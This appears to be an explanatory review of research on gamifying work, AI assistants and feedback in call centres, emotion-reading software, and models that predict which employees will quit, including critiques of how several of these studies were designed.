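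The experiment lasted 18 days and had three groups. One played a basketball game made by professional designers, another saw only a leaderboard on a big screen, and the third had neither. In the game, a sale to someone who had already contacted the company counted as a layup, and a sale from a cold call counted as a jump shot, which was worth more points. Large screens showed animations and team standings, and random daily bonuses helped losing teams catch up. The winners got champagne but no money.

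Mollick and Rothbard surveyed the players before and after about their feelings and their consent to the game, meaning how willingly they embraced it. They took sales figures from the company. Players who embraced the game felt better about work than the control group did, and players who resisted it felt worse. Neither group sold more, and sales among the resisters fell slightly. Winning made little difference to how people felt.

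These results show that an average can hide opposite reactions, but they don't show that consent caused the good mood. The researchers assigned the game at random but not people's attitude towards it, so a salesman who already disliked his job could dislike the game for the same reason. The paper also reports that the strongest predictor of consent was immersion in "non-work worlds", according to a passage quoted in CommerceLab's *How a Wharton School research paper's findings on gamification got completely warped*. Consent may therefore depend more on who the employees are than on how well a manager presents the game.

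A follow-up with about 150 students came closer to testing the effect of choice. Everyone had to play a game, but they could ask for a farming theme or an orcs-and-wizards theme, with the same rules for both. Players who got the theme they hadn't asked for reported paying less attention. This suggests that employers should not ask for preferences and then ignore them. It is weaker evidence that offering a choice works better than never offering one.

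Amazon's policy of letting people opt out seems reasonable in light of the sales experiment, since it spares those whom a game would annoy. *Are we having fun at work yet*, in strategy+business, describes interviews at two European telemarketing firms where sales contests also irritated some staff or made them anxious, particularly when the contest seemed peripheral to the job and the prize was something like a fancy pen.

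### A counter on the sewing line

Showing workers a number on a screen is sometimes enough to make them treat their work as a game. Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, studied a factory in India that makes men's suits. In late 2012, the factory installed scanners on two of its nine trouser lines and one of its three jacket lines, choosing the ones closest to the engineers who maintained the equipment. Workers scanned a tag on each garment before sewing it. A small screen then showed how many pieces they had done and their efficiency as a percentage of a target.

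Nobody attached a reward or punishment to these numbers. Workers earned the same fixed daily wage as before, the targets did not change, and supervisors ignored the data, which they could read only on a computer on another floor. The factory assigned its 1,647 line workers to whichever posts were vacant, so workers on different lines had similar skills.

Many workers turned the display into a contest with themselves, which Ranganathan and Benson call auto-gamification. The workers aimed for 100%, although the engineers expected only 80% and the average was about 60%. One compared watching the screen to following live cricket scores. They played alone and did not discuss their scores, even at lunch.

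To estimate the effect, they compared the change on lines that got scanners with the change on lines that did not, using daily records from 2009 to 2014. Efficiency is the standard time for a garment divided by the time the line took, so a garment with a standard time of 30 minutes that takes 50 has an efficiency of 60%. They also used records from part of 2012 to compare individual tasks within the trouser lines.

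| Type of work | Efficiency with scanners, before and after | Efficiency without scanners, before and after | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouser lines | 64.2% → 73.0% | 59.4% → 60.1% | +8.1 |
| Jacket lines | 68.8% → 63.9% | 57.5% → 62.1% | −9.4 |
| Simpler trouser tasks | 60.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 57.2% | +5.0 (marginal) |
| Harder trouser tasks | 71.6% → 66.4% | 65.4% → 64.4% | −4.2 |

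The 8.1-point gain on the trouser lines amounts to about 12.5% more output for the same wage. Ranganathan and Benson think the effect depended on whether the count was a fair measure of the work. It was fair for someone sewing the same straight seam all day, and it gave her a sense of progress. Jacket workers saw their job as a craft in which a single wrinkle could spoil a piece. The count didn't measure what they were proud of, and one said it reduced them to a number. In self-determination theory's terms, the same screen was informational for some workers and controlling for others.

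The result for jackets is uncertain because it comes from one line that had already lost most of its lead before the scanners arrived. That line was 11.2 points ahead of the other jacket lines over the whole period before the scanners, but its monthly lead averaged only about 3 points in the last 12 months of that period. After the scanners arrived, its lead was 1.8 points. Most of the 9.4-point fall may therefore have causes other than the scanners. The comparison within the trouser lines is better evidence that measurement can slow people down on harder tasks, although "harder" there means only that the standard time for the task is more than 45 seconds.

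The scanners did not affect retention. About 1% of workers quit each week before and after the scanners were introduced, which adds up to about 40% of any group within a year. Trouser workers told the researchers that the screen made a boring job fun, and they worked considerably faster, but there is no sign that they stayed longer. The study did not measure fatigue or strain.

Crude counts have recently caused similar trouble in offices. In 2026 Amazon ranked employees by how much they used AI tools and rewarded them with internal badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon closed the ranking, saying it had met its goal. Employees told 404 Media they suspected it was closed because people could easily cheat and were wasting expensive computing. One admitted cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

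At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens (the small units of text that an AI model processes) they used. Fortune (2026) reports that the total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per employee. The leaderboard came down after press coverage, but Meta's chief technology officer publicly endorsed heavy use and linked it to much higher productivity. Burawoy would have recognized this as a game that workers start themselves and that serves an aim of management. The ranking did not measure whether the tokens produced anything useful.

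### Badges, needs and novelty

Experiments on gamification are much more common in education than at work. In *The Gamification of Learning* (2020), Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner pooled studies of games, points and similar features in teaching. On average, students gained 0.49 standard deviations in knowledge, 0.36 in motivation and 0.25 in behaviour such as skills or participation. Only the gain in knowledge remained stable when Sailer and Homner counted only the most rigorous studies.

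A later meta-analysis by Li, Hew and Du (2024) estimated the effect of gamification on each psychological need separately. Gamification raised students' sense of autonomy by 0.64 standard deviations and their sense of competence by 0.28, while their intrinsic motivation rose by 0.26. The estimate for relatedness was 1.78, which is too large to take at face value. The small effect on competence is surprising, because designers usually justify points and badges as feedback on how well people are doing. Many badges may only show that someone turned up or finished a task, which is little information about their skill.

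An employer can't use these averages to predict the effect of a ranking in a warehouse, because students are trying to learn something for themselves and don't risk dismissal for coming last. The meta-analyses also combine many designs, so they don't separate the effects of badges, rankings and teams.

Novelty accounts for some of the benefit. In a 14-week study of 756 students, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of gamification began to shrink after about four weeks and kept shrinking for two to six weeks, then partly recovered as students got used to the system. If workers react similarly, the 18-day sales contest ended before the novelty would have worn off. Jane McGonigal, a game designer, told Bensinger that competition at work is enjoyable only for a short time, because people who fall behind stop having fun.

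The garment factory suggests that some games last longer. Ranganathan and Benson's figures cover about two years after the scanners arrived, and workers were still describing their private contests in 2015. A contest with oneself may keep motivating people for longer than a public ranking, since nobody has to come last. But the published estimate is an average over the two years, so the effect could have been larger at the start.

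### Pace and injuries

A game that makes people work faster might also injure more of them, especially in jobs with constant lifting, reaching and twisting. The evidence so far is about quotas and pace, not games. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, an investigation of Amazon. The report said that the company's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that found a link between working speed and injuries. Amazon called the report misleading and said it later found the internal analysis was flawed.

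The gap between Amazon and its competitors does not by itself show that speed causes injuries, because Amazon's warehouses also differ in size, equipment and perhaps how carefully managers record injuries. A link between speed and injury within one company is better evidence, but faster workers may also be doing different tasks. Quotas still plausibly do harm, because a worker who must account for every few minutes between scans has less time to rest, fetch a ladder or ask for help with a heavy box. A Vice article critical of the games also blames the quotas for endangering workers.

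The games could add to this harm or have no effect on it. A worker who picks 500 items an hour to win a race makes more movements than the quota requires, but she can stop playing when her shoulder hurts, though she still has to meet the quota. Comparing injuries at sites with and without games wouldn't show whether the games add to the harm, because they run at stations where robots bring the shelves, and that work is already more repetitive.

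A better test would switch the games on and off at random across similar workstations while keeping the quota the same. A second test would relax the quota, or stop disciplining people for missing it, at randomly chosen sites without changing the games. Amazon could run both with its existing scanners and injury records if it also counted the workers who quit because they were in pain.

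## AI help and feedback in call centres and sales teams

Amazon's games are meant to speed up a task without changing it. Call centres have also used software that helps workers do their jobs, by suggesting what to say during a conversation or pointing out mistakes afterwards. If such help makes people better at a stressful job, they may be more willing to stay in it.

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. In a 2023 draft, they reported a 14% gain from a sample of 5,179 agents.

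### How the assistant worked

The employer, a Fortune 500 company, sells business software to small American firms. Most of its agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat, often talking to several customers at once. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what the problem was.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model far weaker than today's. The assistant's maker trained the model further on the company's past chats, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. Another round of training favoured replies that expressed empathy and cited the right technical documents.

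During a chat, the assistant showed possible replies and links to the company's documentation to the agent but not to the customer. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When the model had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing. The system was designed to make support quick and successful, not to keep agents in the job, so any effect on attrition was a by-product.

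After a pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, the company extended the tool in stages, mostly that autumn and winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two people taught these sessions and the software budget was limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. By the end of the study, 1,636 agents had used the tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout to compare the change in agents' output after they got the tool with the change among agents who didn't have it, adjusting for the month and each agent's time in the job. This is weaker than a field experiment because managers decided who went first. Before getting the tool, agents solved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. The method removes a constant gap like this, but not a difference in how fast the two groups would have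 improved without the tool.

### Who gained from it

The 15% gain means agents solved 0.30 more problems per hour. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customers' satisfaction ratings and the share of problems solved did not reliably change.

The gains varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no reliable change. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year's experience showed no gain. New agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

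Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. Weaker agents began to write more like strong ones in their chats, which fits this explanation. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own habits. With the tool, they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower ratings, yet they followed its suggestions more often over time. They may have found it easier to accept an adequate suggestion than to think of a better reply.

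A large experiment in China found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience who handled refunds, returns and similar problems for the online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change the share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem, which averaged 38%. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which partly explains the small effects.

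The agents who had the best ratings beforehand got lower ratings with the tool, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted these agents' routines, because they took longer to return to a conversation after switching to another one. Both studies therefore give employers a reason to let their best agents turn the assistant off.

### Attrition and customers' behaviour

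Industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, and that each departure costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000. They stated in the abstract of their 2023 working paper that AI assistance "increases employee retention", but left this claim out of the abstract of their November 2024 manuscript. In that manuscript, they advise more caution about their attrition results than about their main results.

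Among agents with less than six months' experience, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower for those with the tool, compared with a usual rate of 25%. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

The comparison itself could also exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded the months before an agent received the tool, because an agent who later received it cannot have quit in those months. But this leaves too few people who stayed in the group without the tool. Suppose 100 new agents don't have the tool in March, 10 of them quit, and 40 of the remaining 90 get it in April. The true attrition rate for March is 10%, but excluding those 40 agents raises the measured rate to 10 out of 60, or 17%. The tool would then seem to reduce attrition even if it did nothing.

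The evidence that customers became more pleasant is stronger, because it comes from following the same agents over time. Customers in these chats sometimes swear at agents or type in capitals. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of each side's messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). After agents got the assistant, the tone of their customers' messages improved by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats.

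Agents may have stayed because they received less abuse, which would be a good reason to stay. But nobody asked them about their stress or whether they enjoyed the work more, and the researchers had no pay records. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of an agent's pay, so faster work may have raised earnings at first. Managers said the company usually adjusts its targets when too many people reach them. Agents could then be handling more chats for the same pay, although each chat would be less unpleasant.

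### What agents can do without the tool

An agent's score while using an AI assistant does not show whether she has become more skilled. Suppose she solves 2.0 problems an hour before she gets the assistant and 2.6 with it six months later. If she still solves 2.4 when the software fails, most of the gain is her own skill, but if she drops to 2.0, all of it came from the tool. Even at 2.4, she could have learned less than she would have without the assistant, if colleagues who didn't have one reached 2.5 through six months of ordinary practice.

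The key test of whether software supports competence, one of the three needs in self-determination theory, is whether agents learn from it or come to depend on it. Agents can take what they learn to another employer and use it to tell when a suggestion is wrong. If they depend on the tool, they are worth less to employers that don't have it, and may stay because they have fewer places to go.

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the larger outages to test how agents performed without it. Compared with before agents got the tool, chats were about 10% to 15% shorter while it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Agents probably weren't really faster without the help, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Outages were rare, and customers may have had easier questions at those times.

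During outages one month after agents got the tool, they were hardly faster than before they had it, but during outages after three months they were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved, although those who had mostly ignored them had gained just as many months of ordinary experience. That suggests agents learned from the suggestions, perhaps by trying a new phrase and seeing how the customer reacted.

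The test has two weaknesses. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and the keenest learners may have followed them most. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and an agent can shorten a chat by giving up.

### Evidence that help weakens skill

Several recent studies found the opposite. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The experiment varied the cost of each request, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with help overstated how well they would do alone. People who did more of the solving themselves improved more.

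Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker or less interested solvers may have asked more. Wu and colleagues partly deal with this by estimating each person's initial ability separately from the later change.

Studies of students and programmers also suggest that AI help can impair learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which unrestricted AI access improved high-school students' performance during practice but lowered their exam scores once they lost access. The paper treats skill loss as something a firm can control by choosing which workers keep practising. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help weren't significantly faster, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the help passively.

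The most discussed workplace evidence concerns endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out why other researchers dispute that this shows a loss of skill. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

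These findings can be consistent with the call-centre result. Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents adopted an average of only 38% of the suggestions it did make, so they still had a lot of practice at solving problems themselves. By contrast, someone who asks an AI for the solution to a puzzle skips the reasoning that the puzzle was meant to exercise.

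A better assistant may therefore teach agents less. GPT-3 left them with plenty to do, whereas a current model could write nearly every reply. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence on AI at work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that some of beginners' gains in experiments may reflect "passive pasting", or submitting the AI's text unchanged. Ni and colleagues also cite Dell'Acqua (2022), who found that workers often put in less effort as their AI tools improve.

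An employer could check this cheaply by switching the assistant off for a random hour each week and recording how many problems agents solve. The employer would need to exclude those hours from bonus calculations so the test doesn't cost agents money.

### Feedback from software, and the label on it

Feedback given after a conversation avoids part of this problem, because the worker still has to handle the next conversation alone. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of feedback in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*. Their experiment took place at a large Asian financial company, where call-centre staff phone people who are late with loan payments. The 265 employees in the experiment were 20 years old on average, had worked there for about three months, and were still on probation.

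Each employee made 100 calls a day for a month. Every day, either an experienced manager or an AI system reviewed five of an employee's calls and emailed her the passages that contained mistakes, with better wording for each. A mistake might be vague information, a poorly chosen argument or an insult. The AI transcribed the recordings, compared the employee's words with successful scripts and selected recommendations from the company's records.

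The company also randomized what it told employees about the source of their feedback. About half of those who got AI feedback were told a manager had written it, and about half of those who got manager feedback were told it came from the AI. This separates the effect of the feedback itself from the effect of its stated source. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency. The average in the month before was about 9,540, or $1,360.

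| Who wrote the feedback | Employee told "AI" | Employee told "a manager" |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received feedback from the AI collected 12.9% more than those who received it from managers. Being told that the feedback came from AI reduced collections by 5.4%, whether the AI or a manager had written it. The AI's advantage is 6.9% if the employer is honest about the source in both cases (the top left of the table compared with the bottom right), and 13.3% if it uses the AI and lies about it.

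The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more ways to correct each one. Employees who got the AI's emails also corrected more of the mistakes identified in the first week, but that count favours the AI because it had found more mistakes to begin with. The money collected is a more reliable measure of improvement. It shows that employees could do better on calls where they had no help, but not whether the improvement lasted after the daily emails stopped.

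In a survey after the experiment, employees who had been told that their feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about AI replacing them. Tong and colleagues regard this as a bias, because the AI's feedback was better and the company was using AI to assist staff. That seems too harsh, because employees recognized good advice and the label shifted their judgment only a little. The AI label lowered trust by 0.8 points, whereas feedback that AI had actually written raised it by 4.7 points on the same scale.

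Their worry about jobs was also reasonable. The paper cites an estimate that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing agents with AI, and it recommends AI feedback partly because companies would need fewer managers.

Nobody left the company during the month, so the experiment provides no evidence on retention. Tong and colleagues didn't report what employees earned from the extra collections, or how the calls affected the people in debt.

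### Sales coaches that give too much advice

If thorough feedback works because people learn from it, it may fail with people who can't take it all in. Xueming Luo, who also worked on the debt-collection study, and three other researchers tested this at two financial technology companies. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Weingarden, 2020), a press release from the journal that published the work, describes three experiments in which software analysed sales agents' conversations and coached the agents.

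In the first study, 429 agents got either an AI coach or a human one. Agents in the middle of the sales rankings gained the most from the AI coach. Bottom-ranked agents gained little because it gave them more feedback than they could absorb, and top-ranked agents disliked taking advice from software.

In customer support, by contrast, the weakest agents gained the most. This is probably because an agent can send a suggested reply without understanding why it works, but has to understand a coach's advice and remember it for the next call. The second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers limited the feedback given to a new group of 100 low-ranked agents, the agents' performance improved substantially.

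The third experiment assigned 451 agents from the top and bottom of the rankings to an AI coach, a human coach, or a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Both the top and bottom agents did best when a manager passed on the AI's feedback, and the bottom agents gained more from this. A manager can limit how much criticism an agent hears and notice when the agent is already upset. The press release reports sales performance but not whether agents stayed or liked the job better.

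### When a helpful tool works better in secret

The debt-collection experiment presents employers with a dilemma. If telling staff that their feedback comes from an AI makes them perform worse, and perhaps learn less, a manager who wants to help them has a reason to hide the source.

Employees who knew their feedback came from AI did better than those who were correctly told that theirs came from managers, so AI feedback still works when workers know its source. The advice itself is not manipulative, but lying about who wrote it is, because the lie added to performance only as long as employees believed it. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did not know why their messages appeared, but nobody told them that an astronomer was writing them.

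The secret would also be hard to keep. The experiment lasted a month, and company policy forbade staff to discuss their feedback with one another. Over a year, somebody would notice that a manager who supposedly reviews calls by hand never misses a mistake. Once employees learned the truth, they might distrust all their feedback, including what managers had written themselves.

Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to longer-serving staff and human feedback to newcomers, because labelling feedback as AI-generated reduced collections only among people who had been there for about three months or less. Their figures make this advice doubtful. The label reduced newcomers' collections by about 770 to 830 a day, while AI feedback raised the average employee's by about 1,420. If newcomers benefit as much as everyone else, they would still collect roughly 600 more a day with labelled AI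 feedback than with a manager's. Even the "longer-serving" staff had been there for no more than seven months.

Having managers deliver the AI's feedback is more promising, provided they disclose that it came from AI. Luo's third experiment shows that AI feedback delivered by managers can work, although the press release doesn't mention whether agents knew that software had produced the advice. An employer could also address the fear behind the drop in performance by promising not to use the recordings to dismiss people or to train a replacement. A company could test whether such a promise helps by randomizing which agents receive it, as this one randomized the label, but it would have to keep the promise after the test.

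### When software judges the work

People accept advice from software more easily than decisions it makes for them. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, of how people respond when software can overrule them. The study's evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers debated in 2010 whether to approve ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism such as spam or deliberate falsehoods. At the time, ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism.

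The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. Contributors objected to a bot that could undo their work. They couldn't argue with the bot, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could tell the developers to change it. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

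The resistance was useful because the people whose edits ClueBot wrongly removed were the best source of information about its mistakes. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, concludes that employers should let staff challenge and correct such systems.

Wikipedia is a favourable case, however, because its volunteers could debate in public and leave without losing any income. A call-centre worker on probation is less free to complain about the software that scores her calls, so an employer might mistake her silence for acceptance. The study also didn't measure whether the right to appeal kept contributors on the site. Still, the Amazon workers who depended on a friendly manager to correct their time records would probably value a formal procedure.

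### Tools that read emotions

Some call-centre software tries to judge how people feel as well as what they say. It typically analyses the pace, pauses and tone of speech during a call, then prompts the agent to slow down or show more empathy. Some vendors also claim their products can detect when an agent is stressed and suggest a break. The European Union now bans most systems that infer workers' emotions.

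The American insurer MetLife gave its call-centre staff a coaching tool called Cogito, which Weingarden mentions as an example of how AI coaching has spread. MetLife's purchase shows that its managers expected the tool to help, but not that the software can recognize stress or that its prompts make anyone feel better. The debt-collection experiment doesn't test either claim, because its AI compared the wording of calls with successful scripts and did not coach employees on their own feelings.

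The closest independent evidence comes from the customer-support assistant, whose training favoured empathetic replies. Customers became noticeably more polite, but the tone score of agents' messages rose by only 0.02 points from an already very high level. Customers may have been more polite because agents solved problems faster and wrote clearer English, not because they sounded kinder. The assistant brought about the improvement by suggesting wording, without trying to infer agents' emotions.

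Prompts to show empathy could even add to the strain. After a customer insults her, an agent may have to sound warm while feeling angry, and an on-screen warning that she doesn't sound warm enough gives her one more thing to manage. The software may also mistake a cold, an accent or a naturally flat voice for a lack of warmth.

A suggestion to take a break is more clearly supportive, but only if the agent can afford to take one. If part of her pay depends on chats per hour, a ten-minute break costs her money unless the employer excludes that time from the calculation.

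To test whether reading emotions adds anything, an employer could randomly assign agents to breaks timed by the software, the same number of breaks at random times, or no additional breaks, then compare the groups' exhaustion, sick leave and calls. Random breaks might work just as well. A rule that anyone can take five minutes after an abusive call would also help, without the need for software to detect how agents feel.

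## Predicting which employees will quit

Some software estimates which salaried employees will resign over the coming months, so that a manager can act before they do. This is harder than predicting when a Galaxy Zoo volunteer would stop, because a volunteer's clicks gave the model new data about twice a minute, while an office worker's file may gain only one pay rise and one performance review a year. Each employee also provides at most one example of a resignation.

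### How a quit model works

The employer starts with old personnel records, say from January of last year, and labels each person by whether they resigned within a fixed period afterward, such as six months or a year. An algorithm then finds the combinations of facts that were more common among people who left. It uses these patterns and current records to give each employee a risk score, which is their estimated chance of resigning over the same length of time from now.

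SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, lists typical inputs: age, time with the company, recent promotions and raises, performance ratings, sick leave and survey answers. An early model at the bank Credit Suisse also used the performance rating of each employee's manager. According to SHRM, the bank thought ten facts were enough to estimate an employee's chance of leaving that year.

*Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (Ribes, Touahri and Perthame, 2017) describes a model for about 1,000 employees in the same kind of job at an unnamed company. Roughly 20% of them resigned each year. Newcomers and people who had spent more than four years in one role were the most at risk. Age and gender predicted so little that the researchers dropped both from the model.

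The best models may be worse at telling leavers from stayers than their very good results suggest. Those results came from mixing both years of data in training and testing. When the team trained on one year and tested on the other, which is closer to what an employer needs, the results were less robust. The model also predicted that 41.5% of the current staff would leave, about twice the usual share. One likely cause is that the team had made leavers more common in the training data to stop the algorithm from labelling nearly everyone a stayer.

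### IBM's 95% accuracy

In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees would leave in the next six months. Arkansas Online (2019) reports that the system considered thousands of factors, including time in the job, recent promotions and how a person's pay compared with that of others inside and outside IBM. The system alerted managers, who, Rometty said, were told to "do something now so it never enters their mind".

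An accuracy figure like 95% means little without the share of employees who quit. For example, two models might predict resignations at a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of whom will resign in the next six months.

| | Model that predicts nobody will quit | Model that flags 135 people |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers it flags (of 50) | 0 | 40 |
| Stayers it flags (of 950) | 0 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |

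The first model is useless, even though it has the higher accuracy. The second finds most of the leavers, but 70% of the people it flags were going to stay. Even Crunchr, which sells workforce software, warns customers about this problem in *Predicting Employee Turnover*. Judging IBM's claim would require knowing how many of the leavers its model caught and how many of the people it flagged left. BenefitsPRO (2019) reports that IBM said little about how the technology worked.

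IBM also claimed that the programme had saved it more than $300 million through better retention. IBM's own report, *The business case for AI in HR*, gives a figure of $107 million for 2017, which covers every use of AI in human resources, from recruitment to chatbots. The report concedes that nobody can show unequivocally that such a return came from the software. Retention savings are especially easy to inflate. If the company in the example counted every flagged employee who stayed as a success, it could claim 95 successes even if its managers had done nothing.

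### Genpact's mood scores

Genpact, a professional-services firm with more than 115,000 employees in 2022, relies more on asking people how they feel. Since 2018 a chatbot called Amber has messaged employees at least four times a year, and eight to ten times in a new hire's first six months. It asks what is working and what isn't, then gives each person a mood score. Piyush Mehta, Genpact's head of human resources, explained the system to Burton and Confino (2022) in *How an A.I. chatbot is helping Genpact retain employees and predict attrition*. Mehta could see scores for individuals and the whole company, and managers also received responses.

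Genpact separately used patterns in employees' emails to predict who would quit. It used the subject lines but not the content. When the company identified someone as likely to leave, it told her manager to get her onto its internal learning platform. It also checked when she had last received a reward and how long she had been in her role. It moved some bored employees to another function.

Mehta said that employees who respond to inFeedo's chatbot, Amber, are twice as likely to stay as those who don't, and the company still advertises this. The comparison doesn't show that Amber makes employees stay. About 35% of employees did not respond, and Mehta gave the likely reason: "If I'm not happy, I'm not responding." If the people who answer are contented and 90% of them stay, while those who don't answer are unhappy and 45% of them stay, the ratio is two to one even if the chatbot has no effect.

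The same problem affects Genpact's claim that people who study for 15 minutes a day have three times the engagement and retention of those who study for less than 15 minutes a month. Fortune (2024) reports that the company ties learning to promotion, so employees who plan to stay have more reason to study.

Since 2020, Genpact has also tied 10% of the bonuses of its chief executive and top 150 leaders to the mood scores. That gives them a reason to improve people's jobs, but they gain just as much if employees become wary of complaining. Mehta cited the wide variation in scores between groups as evidence that employees answer honestly. The variation shows that some people are willing to give bad scores, but not how many hold back.

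### Why risk is the wrong target

To decide whom to help, a manager needs to know the uplift, which is the difference an intervention makes to each person's chance of staying. Even a perfect forecast of who will quit would not provide this.

In this invented example, a company has 400 employees in four equal groups. The intervention is a career talk with a manager, who can offer a transfer.

| Group of 100 employees | Stay without the talk | Stay with the talk | Uplift, in percentage points |
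|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away or going back to university | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Bored after four years in one role | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Content and not thinking about other jobs | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Settled and close to retirement | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Managers have time for 100 talks. If they choose the employees most likely to quit, they talk to everyone who is moving away or going back to university, and prevent no resignations. They would prevent about 15 by choosing on uplift, which leads them to the bored employees. Talking to all 400 would prevent only nine resignations, because the conversation prompts some contented people to wonder what they could earn elsewhere. Machine Learning Times calls people like the bored employees "persuadables" and people like the contented ones "do-not-disturbs".

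Marketing departments have tested retention messages on customers. *Segment Discovery* (2024) describes an experiment in which an online retailer sent messages to a random group of subscribers. The messages had almost no effect on those who were already likely to stay. In a later analysis, *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), the customers most likely to leave reacted badly to retention messages, possibly because they found them intrusive. An employee has more to lose by leaving than a subscriber does, so the same pattern may not hold at work.

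There is much less research on employees. Rombaut and Guerry (2020) say their paper, *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*, is the first to use uplift modelling in human-resources analytics. They review known retention strategies and explain how to estimate from personnel data which strategy works for which kind of employee. But managers tend to invest in people they expect to keep, so unless an employer gave out raises or training at random, such data can mislead in the same way as DiDi's logs.

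Ribes and colleagues simulated retention policies by editing employees' records, for example by reducing the time each manager had spent in the post, and rerunning their quit model. Rotating managers cut the predicted share of leavers from 41.5% to 32.3%, and choosing the most suitable policy for each person cut it to 24%. These results show only how the model's predictions change when a record is edited, so real employees may respond differently to a new manager. If long-serving managers tend to run the departments with the dullest work, for example, people may be quitting because of the work, which a new manager wouldn't change.

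Experiments avoid this problem, but they need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the resignation rate from 30% to 15%, an employer needs about 120 people in each of two groups. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 in each, which is more staff than most employers have.

### What experiments with managers found

Better management can reduce quitting without any forecast of who will quit. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) describes an experiment in a chain of 238 grocery stores in an eastern EU country, where 70% to 90% of the workforce quit each year. In September 2015 the chief executive and the head of human resources wrote to the managers of randomly chosen stores, asking them to "do what they can" to reduce quitting, and in particular to talk to employees, train newcomers and listen to their problems.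 The letter offered no bonus for success.

Cashiers' monthly quit rate fell by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, or a fifth to a quarter of the rate in stores that got no letter. The effect lasted nine months and then faded. A reminder a year after the first letter brought it back for a shorter time. In other stores, managers received only materials about career opportunities to pass on to staff, and these materials had little effect.

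Sales did not rise, even though stores with more quitting had sold less before the experiment. Surveys suggest this was because managers who got the letter spent about 20 minutes more a day on staff and correspondingly less on customers. The company still saved money on hiring and training. Friebel and colleagues estimate that cost at about €250 per departure, so a typical store with 20 cashiers saved roughly €100 a month.

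The benefit to the cashiers is less clear. They earned close to the minimum wage and many disliked their working conditions, and the letter didn't change their pay or conditions. But more than half of those who quit were unemployed three months later, so some who stayed because a manager listened to them probably avoided unemployment.

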